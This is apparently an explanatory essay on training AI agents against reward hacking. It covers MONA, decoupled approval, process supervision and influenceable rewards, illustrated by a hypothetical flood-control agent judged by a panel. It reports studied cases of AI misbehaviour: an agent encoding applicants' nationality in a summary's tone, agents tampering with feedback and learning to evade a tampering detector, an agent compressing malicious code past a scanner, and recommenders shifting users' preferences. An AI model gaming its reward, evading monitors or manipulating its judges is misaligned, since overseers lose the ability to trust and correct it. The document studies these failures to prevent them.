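An overseer who doubts their own foresight might prefer to see how a plan works out before approving it. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. A frozen model read the agent's summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent's horizon was still one step, but the cheating returned. The agent learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions depended on that tone.

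The approval now depended on this chain:

summary → frozen model's decision → reward for the decision → approval

The last link made the reward for the current step depend on the later outcome, so a short horizon no longer excluded that outcome. Freezing the model that decided on applications prevented the agent from developing a code with its later self. But the agent didn't need a code, because a negative summary already made the frozen model more likely to reject an applicant. When a language model instead rated the summary without seeing the resulting decision, the agent did not learn to use nationality.

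The flood council could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its board has an older AI model simulate the rest of the year under each monthly plan, and bases its approval on the mark that a simulated panel gives. Plans with charming letters to residents would get higher marks and more approval. The board would then be rewarding lobbying, although no member had ever judged it useful.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on the consequences of carrying it out. They list six ways to form an approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

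| Basis of the approval | In the flood program | How a bad plan could win approval |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the step would help the overseer finish the task | An engineer asks if the plan would help her run the program herself | Seldom, though good plans beyond her ability fail too |
| The overseer's prediction of the step's value if the agent continues | The board asks how much the plan would reduce flood damage | By sounding better than it is |
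| A stronger predictor's forecast | The board consults a prediction market on the final mark | Traders expect lobbying to work |
| The result when the overseer finishes the task | An official takes over after the first month and gets a mark | The agent's notes steer the official into completing a trick |
| The result when the agent finishes in a simulator | A simulated panel marks a simulated year | By any trick that works in the simulator |
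| The result when the agent finishes for real | The December mark | By any trick that works on the panel |

The main experiments used approval of the kind in the second row, and the failed experiment was closest to the fourth. The third row shows why it is risky to let even a well-designed market replace the board. Accurate traders would price in the effect of lobbying, whether or not it was legitimate. The council could avoid this by asking traders to predict pump failures instead of marks, provided that the agent couldn't influence the pump tests.

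### What MONA gives up

MONA does not prevent tricks that fit inside a single step. In the programming task, an agent could write code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues discouraged this only with the penalty for long code. MONA also does not prevent a chatbot from flattering its user within a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step tricks are easier to detect and usually do less damage, and they advise designers to make each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately.

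The other drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognize. In move 37 of their second game in 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would have had trouble learning that move, because no human approver would have rated it highly.

The agent can still do better than its overseer. Let V(s) be the score an expert could expect from state s onward, and let the approval for an action be the expected V of the state it leads to. An agent that always picks the action with the highest immediate reward plus approval then scores at least as well as the expert from every state. The expert only has to recognize a good position, which is often easier than finding the move that leads to it. But if the expert's method involves a trick that the reward doesn't penalize,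 positions that set up the trick will also get high approval.

Removing an incentive from one stage of training also doesn't remove goals that a model acquired elsewhere. A model that already has the goal of getting high marks from the panel might use an approved plan to pursue it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and they add that each step in a series might look best to the overseer and the series might still end in a trick that nobody foresaw.

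MONA's designers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, which posed limited risks and whose reward hacking developers could usually notice and patch. They made an exception for cases where even rare disguised failures would be intolerable and developers didn't trust their monitors. For example, an agent trained to make money might start sending ransomware, and a scanner might catch it. Ordinary training against the scanner could teach the agent to compress the malicious code so that the scanner missed it. With MONA, compression would earn no reward unless the overseer saw some use for it. The case for waiting to use MONA has since weakened, because OpenAI's agents have worked for days to find out how a program was scoring them.

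### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses a problem MONA leaves open, in which an action corrupts its own approval. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. Training uses the answer only to adjust the probability of the action the agent asked about.

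Suppose an agent is equally likely to work, which deserves 1 point, or to press a button, which deserves nothing but adds 10 points to whatever score the supervisor enters. If the agent asks the supervisor to score the action it takes, working earns 1 and pressing earns 10. With decoupling, the agent presses the button half the time whichever action it asks about, so both scores rise by an average of 5. Working then earns 6 and pressing earns 5, so training favors work.

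The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the feedback, and the agent could push the blocks. An ordinary agent tampered with them in 78 percent of episodes and collected almost no apples. An agent trained on approval with a one-step horizon tampered in 18 percent, mostly when it met a block on its way to an apple. Decoupling reduced this to 6 percent, the same rate as for an agent trained on rewards it couldn't tamper with.

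Uesato and colleagues also tried using a detector to penalize tampering. The detector had caught every case when they tested it on another agent, but the agent they trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

The researchers assume in their proofs that tampering raises the score of every possible question equally. That isn't true of what they call "self-aggrandizing actions," which raise the score of questions about themselves. They suspect that decoupling can still work if the agent seldom takes such actions, and it did work in the apple world, where the assumption didn't strictly hold. But persuasion is often self-aggrandizing. If the flood agent writes an essay on the value of site visits for panelists, the board may give higher scores to site visits but not to pump repairs. Decoupling wouldn't cancel out the effect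 of that slanted argument, though it would if the essay had only put the board in a good mood.

The paper also describes a simpler arrangement, in which the agent proposes an action in writing and a person scores it before the agent acts. The action can't affect its own score because the score comes first. This suits monthly plans better than decoupling does, since the board wouldn't have to evaluate plans that nobody intends to carry out. The agent can still influence the score, mainly through how it words the proposal.

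### Marking every step

Process-based feedback, or process supervision, scores the steps of a task as well as its result. Developers often use it to mark solutions to mathematics problems line by line. It differs from MONA, though the two can look alike. The agents that cheated in the programming and loan experiments were also scored on every step. They cheated because training also let the final reward influence their first step, so they learned to write summaries that both satisfied the monitor and led to a higher final reward.

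Developers have good reason to want step scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that rewarding only the final state of a long task leaves the steps in between unconstrained, so agents can find degenerate shortcuts. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes some newer reward models that score an agent's progress at each step or grade software work against a rubric. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists methods that add step scores to a reward for the final result.

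Some methods score steps without asking anyone to judge them. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, for example, works backward from the result to find which steps deserve credit. This makes training more efficient when the result is trustworthy, as when a program checks a proof. But if the result is a panel's mark, a step gets credit for helping to sway the panel. MONA therefore rules out step scores that come from outcomes, however detailed the scores are.

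### Foresight or hindsight?

Liang and colleagues address the opposite problem, that an AI can mislead a judge who has to predict the future, by showing the judge a simulated outcome before asking for a rating.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that this helps with sycophancy, which takes only one step, but that feedback based on outcomes encourages schemes that take several steps, and they cite their result with the frozen model. For future superhuman systems, they would rather keep judging in advance and improve the judges.

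The loan result is a limited objection to hindsight, because the agent wrote the summary that determined the outcome and the reward favored discrimination that the designers didn't want. Hindsight works well when the agent can't influence what is being judged and the reward matches what people want. The shopping experiment met both conditions, since the chatbot couldn't change whether a television had 8K resolution and the shopper wanted a suitable television. A panel's mark after a year of contact with the agent meets neither condition, so the objection applies to it in full.

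Judges who evaluate plans in advance will approve some that merely sound good and reject some good ones that they don't understand. Judges who wait for the outcomes will be less easily fooled by promises, but they will reward any long-term scheme that exploits a flaw in how they measure outcomes, perhaps without anyone noticing.

The choice between advance approval and a later verdict depends on whether the agent can more easily mislead a judge about a plan or manipulate the result. For a small purchase, a few sentences can mislead a buyer, while the product's features are easy to check. In a year-long program, the agent has many ways to shape the records and the panel, but a board of engineers can question a written plan before anything happens. If models become so persuasive that one document can win over a careful engineer, advance approval will lose much of its advantage.

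Some hindsight may be compatible with MONA. The board could look at a simulation of how water would flow through the city if the agent completed its plan. This is safer than simulating the panel because the tone of a report can't affect how water flows. The agent could still learn to exploit errors in the simulation, and the board would have to treat the result as evidence instead of adopting it as the score.

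### A board for the flood program

The council could appoint two flood engineers and an emergency planner as a board. At the start of each month, the agent would submit alternative plans, and the board would score how much each would reduce flood damage. At the end of the month, an engineer chosen at random would check whether the agent had done the work it proposed. Training would treat each month as a separate episode, with the board's score as the approval and the engineer's check as the immediate reward.

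The board would see drain measurements and pump tests from earlier months, because it can't judge a plan without knowing the state of the city. If April's repairs failed, it could insist on different repairs in May, but it wouldn't change April's score. The board would never see the panel's marks, even those from earlier years or other cities. If it did, it might notice that programs with receptions for residents get good marks, and start approving receptions.

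The panel could still mark the program in December, and the council could use the mark to decide whether to renew the contract. The developer would have to keep the mark out of training. If the developer ran ten versions of the agent and kept the one with the best marks, this would still select for influence over panels, though much more weakly than training on the marks.

This arrangement also avoids much of the delay and scarcity that make yearly verdicts hard to train on, because a board can score a plan without anyone carrying it out. If a hundred boards each scored ten written plans a week, they would match the 5,120 questions in Future-as-Label in a little over five weeks. With one verdict per board per year, that would take 51 years. An agent trained on written plans would still need practice in carrying them out.

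The agent's best remaining trick would be to disguise a bad plan as a good one, for instance by calling a reception an evacuation briefing. A commenter on the blog post about *MONA* suggests telling human raters to value clarity as well as progress. Raters would then prefer a series of clear steps to a leap they can't follow, even if the leap is correct and reaches the same conclusion. The commenter also proposes having AI debaters point out flaws, such as a step that only rephrases an earlier one. The board could adopt both ideas, although debaters built on the same model as the agent might miss the same flaws.

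A month gives the agent enough time to win over the engineer who will check its work, unless the council waits until the last day to draw the engineer's name. Weekly plans would leave less time for this, but the board would have to read 52 sets of plans a year instead of 12, and its members would be easier to fool when tired.

The board members might also grow fond of the agent, even though it had no incentive to charm them in advance. Because each month's approval stands alone, the council could replace a member at any time without disrupting training. But the council couldn't rely on the panel's marks to correct the board. If the engineers underrated the main culvert, the agent would learn to neglect it, and training would keep rewarding that neglect until somebody measured the culvert and changed the engineers' minds.

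## Whose judgment should count if the system has changed the judge?

A good judge should respond to evidence, including evidence from the system it is judging. Suppose the board underrates the main culvert, and the flood agent sends a camera through and finds a crack that every inspector has missed. A board that ignored everything the agent told it would be independent but badly informed, and it would go on neglecting the culvert.

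Armstrong and colleagues' definition of an uninfluenceable reward allows this if some fact has already settled the right standard, because the agent's evidence then only reveals that standard. But people often have no settled standard. A panelist who had never thought about hospitals may come to care about them after reading one of the agent's reports, and it's hard to say that the report only revealed what the panelist already wanted.

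### A person who can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the person's way of evaluating inside the model, where the AI can act on it. At step t, the world is in state sₜ and the person is in a "cognitive state" θₜ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges the AI. The AI takes action aₜ, and the chances of what comes next are

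T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

An action can therefore change the person as well as the world. A person in cognitive state θ values the step at R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), and someone in another state may value the same step differently. Ordinary reinforcement learning has one reward function, but here there is one for each cognitive state, so somebody has to choose which to use to evaluate each step.

In this model, the reward is uninfluenceable if, for every policy π,

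P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀)

where π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. In words, nothing the AI does changes the chances of how the person's views will develop. Read literally, this is very strict, because a panelist who changes their mind after seeing an accurate pump test counts as influenced. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be odd to treat a mere change of belief as a change of reward. But they point out that current methods of learning from people's feedback don't separate beliefs from preferences, and that separating them fully would be very hard.

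### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking them. He gives −100 to a step in which the AI shows him one and 10 to a step in which it does nothing. But a single exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 to further exposure and −100 to the AI doing nothing. If the AI then does nothing, he returns to his original views.

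Suppose the AI's reward at each step is Bob's rating at that step, which is roughly how recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning use clicks. The first exposure then gives a reward of −100 and each later one gives 100, so the total reward for H steps of constant exposure is −100 + 100(H − 1).

| Steps | Total for doing nothing | Total for always influencing Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
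| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 365 | 3,650 | 36,300 |

From three steps on, the best policy is to influence Bob every time, even though Bob would have hated the result when he first met the AI.

A defender of this objective might say that someone who dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist should rate the first exposure far lower than −100. To protect himself over 365 steps, Bob would have to rate it below −32,750. But if he may adjust his ratings to get his way, so may the conspiracy theorist he could become, and Carroll and colleagues point out that each would keep adjusting his ratings to outweigh the other's. Adding up the ratings also assumes that Bob's different selves use the same scale, which philosophers dispute.

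Judging every step by Bob's initial views protects him only because he initially disliked conspiracy theories. If he already believes in them when the AI arrives, the AI's best policy is to keep supplying them. If he later lost interest by chance, the AI would draw him back in against his wishes at the time, which is called "reward lock-in." Asking Bob again every month may not help, because if the AI has kept him believing in them, he will ask for more.

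Acting on a person's initial views can even lead them to abandon those views. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition gets him to write poetry. He comes to hate it, but the AI keeps encouraging him in order to fulfill a wish he no longer has.

### Eight notions of alignment

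Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose evaluation counts. The third column gives the best policy when Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | What the AI does with Bob | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each step | Influences him, given three steps or more | Favors turning people into someone easier to please |
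| Final | The person's at the end | Influences him, even with one step | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in whatever views came first |
| Natural shifts | The one the person would have had at each step without the AI | Leaves him alone | Can't improve on how people develop unaided, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each step, but the AI may not change how their views develop | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |
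| Myopic | The person's now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Would feed a Bob who already believed |
| Privileged | That of one self, which the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Somebody has to pick |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Leaves him alone | Any serious disagreement between selves rules out action |

The flood panel's December mark is closest to the final notion, which the researchers consider the most open to influence. They also see a resemblance to standard RLHF, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them.

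ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, is the researchers' own proposal. A policy qualifies if every possible self expects at least as much from it as from inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ

Among the policies that qualify, the designer picks one for which no alternative would make one self better off without making another worse off. This works for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. Stuck Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. For Bob, only inaction qualifies. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations too. They regard influence on people's preferences as normal and unavoidable, and want designers to govern it.

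Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight notions either permits influence that people wouldn't want or is so cautious that the AI can do little. Their examples are tiny and use numbers they chose, so the examples show that each notion can fail but not how often it would.

Another example suggests that a ninth formula wouldn't solve the problem. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and her AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want the nudges now, but she is glad of them once she has some energy. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same numbers as Bob. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana, but a rule that uses only the numbers must treat them alike. The designer therefore needs other information, such as how each change came about. A richer model could let people rate the change itself, but the designer would still have to decide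 whether to ask Bob before or after it.

### Why a shorter horizon helps only in part

Bob is safe from an AI whose training counts only one or two steps, so one might shorten the horizon, as MONA does. Carroll and colleagues support this idea with a proof for a simplified case where the person has two possible cognitive states and can't go back after changing. Suppose the changed person's ratings would have a higher long-run average than the AI could ever get without the change. An AI that maximizes real-time ratings will then cause the change if its horizon is long enough.

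But some influence increases reward immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and erodes users' trust in the site later, so training accounts for the lost trust only if the horizon is long enough. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. In another of the researchers' examples, leaving a person alone earns 1 point per step. Changing the person loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, earns 9 in the third, and earns one point less each step after that. Changing the person is then the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A designer who cut the horizon from 20 steps to 10 to prevent influence would therefore create an incentive for it.

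People can also easily misjudge how far ahead a system looks. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by how much it was likely to add to a user's viewing over the whole session. Such a system makes one choice at a time, but its prediction depends on what it and the user will do next. If a company keeps retraining the predictor on the latest results, and the predictions become accurate enough, the system reaches the same policy that long-horizon training would have found.

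### Telling legitimate influence from illegitimate

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems must not change people's values illegitimately or prevent legitimate changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says researchers still disagree about how to distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence. Four tests for telling them apart come up repeatedly.

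Consent, which looks like the simplest standard, is hard to apply because a person's requests can conflict and the system can influence them. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Both requests are hers, and the assistant can't honor one without overriding the other. Now suppose the assistant had learned in training that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging good habits did. Her second request would still be sincere, but the assistant would have helped to produce it. The panelists could likewise agree in January to read one report a month, and by June be so used to the agent that they agree to a weekly call.

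Truthfulness is easier to check, because an outsider can compare what the AI said with the facts. But true statements can still sway people. Kanwal and Tran cite Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people favor a medical treatment more when they hear its results as survival rates than as death rates, even if the probabilities are identical. In a city of 30,000 homes, "97 percent of homes would stay dry" and "900 homes would flood" are the same forecast. The council could require both versions, but this wouldn't answer an objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). Information can correct people's mistakes about how to get what they want, but when a well-informed person comes to want something else, the new preference may be no better informed than the old one, so the facts don't determine which should count.

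Another test is whether the person would endorse the change on reflection. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a version of this for "nudges," which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. In their view, a nudge is legitimate if it would leave people better off, "as judged by themselves." Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, takes this to mean the judgment people would give with all the relevant evidence, as much time as they needed and no irrational thinking.

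Suppose someone would rather stay childless, but a government nudges them into adopting. The new parent soon loves the child and is glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes a test based on later approval. Pettigrew thinks it shouldn't pass, since the parent approves only because the nudge changed their values. More reflection wouldn't help, because the parent isn't making a mistake. Pettigrew also finds a problem with requiring approval both before and after the nudge, and draws instead on a theory in which people give weight to the values of all their selves over time. Carroll and colleagues consider this a real advance, but they worry that people who reassess the weights at every decision could end up with inconsistent plans.

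Someone also has to decide which ways of thinking are irrational. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a nudge gets someone to raise their monthly pension payment from £140 to £200. If that person cares much less about their later years than about the present, whether they would endorse the nudge on reflection depends on whether such discounting is irrational, and experts disagree about that. Whoever settles the question in effect becomes the resolver. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, raises a more basic difficulty. Behavioral economists have found that people don't have a stable ranking of their options, so there may be no "purified" preferences for reflection to uncover. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that for life-changing decisions the test may not give a single answer, because people might be happy either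 way.

Kanwal and Tran nevertheless make endorsement at the end of the interaction one of their conditions for an acceptable AI. Bob the conspiracy theorist would happily give it, so protecting him would depend on their proposal's limits on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs.

The remaining test compares the person with who they would have become without the AI, so it doesn't depend on asking someone the AI has already changed. But people also drift into bad views on their own, and a tutor or therapist who doesn't change anyone is useless. The comparison can also be impossible to make. On a social network, any selection of posts will affect the reader, so no selection clearly counts as doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues use the no-AI baseline in their definitions but admit that it is hard to pin down in practice.

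None of these tests works as a definition, but failing one can still be good evidence that something went wrong. If a panelist changed their mind because the agent described an inspection that never happened, the council can disregard the change without needing a theory of legitimate influence. The hard cases are those where everything the agent wrote was true.

### The panel in December

Suppose that in January the flood panel gives equal weight to drainage and evacuation. By December, the city deserves 80 out of 100 for drainage and 40 for evacuation. During the year, the agent has sent the panel accurate reports, which might have focused on streets that stayed dry in small storms or on bedridden residents whom nobody had a plan to move.

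| Panel's standard | Weight on drainage | Weight on evacuation | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50% | 50% | 60 |
| December, after reports on dry streets | 75% | 25% | 70 |
| December, after reports on bedridden residents | 25% | 75% | 50 |

If the panel uses its December standard, the reports on dry streets earn the agent 10 points even though no drain is clearer. With three panelists, the agent can gain those points by persuading just one to raise their mark by 30, since that raises the average by 10.

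If the council holds the panel to the January standard, the agent can't gain from changing the panel's priorities. But the panel must then ignore what it has learned about bedridden residents, even if all three members now think evacuation matters most.

The council could try to prevent manipulation by counting whichever mark is lower, so that the agent has to do well by both standards, but this would give the agent a reason to keep its judges ignorant. Reports on dry streets would no longer earn it anything, while reports on bedridden residents would still lose it 10 points, so it would do best to leave those residents out.

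The best compromise is probably to use the January standard for the agent's reward and the December standard for the city's future plans. The panel would still use everything it had learned about the drains' condition, and an engineer would confirm the facts. The agent would have no reason to promote or prevent a change in the panel's priorities, although it could still change them by accident. But if the agent's training also counts next year's reward, the agent would gain by shaping next year's standard.

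Before adopting the new priorities, the council should find out why they changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes how difficult this can be. When people's moral decisions gradually shift over a series of cases, they may have stopped weighing all the information, or they may have worked out what they really think. A designer would want to ignore the first kind of shift and follow the second, but both can produce the same answers. Panelists who have read twelve monthly reports could have changed their priorities for either reason.

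A second panel could help by starting with the same January standard and learning about the city from engineers, nurses and residents instead of from the agent. If it also came to put evacuation first, the first panel's change was more likely caused by the facts than by how the agent presented them. If it didn't, the council should ask the first panel which reports had changed its mind, and let someone who disagrees with the agent choose a few true stories of their own.
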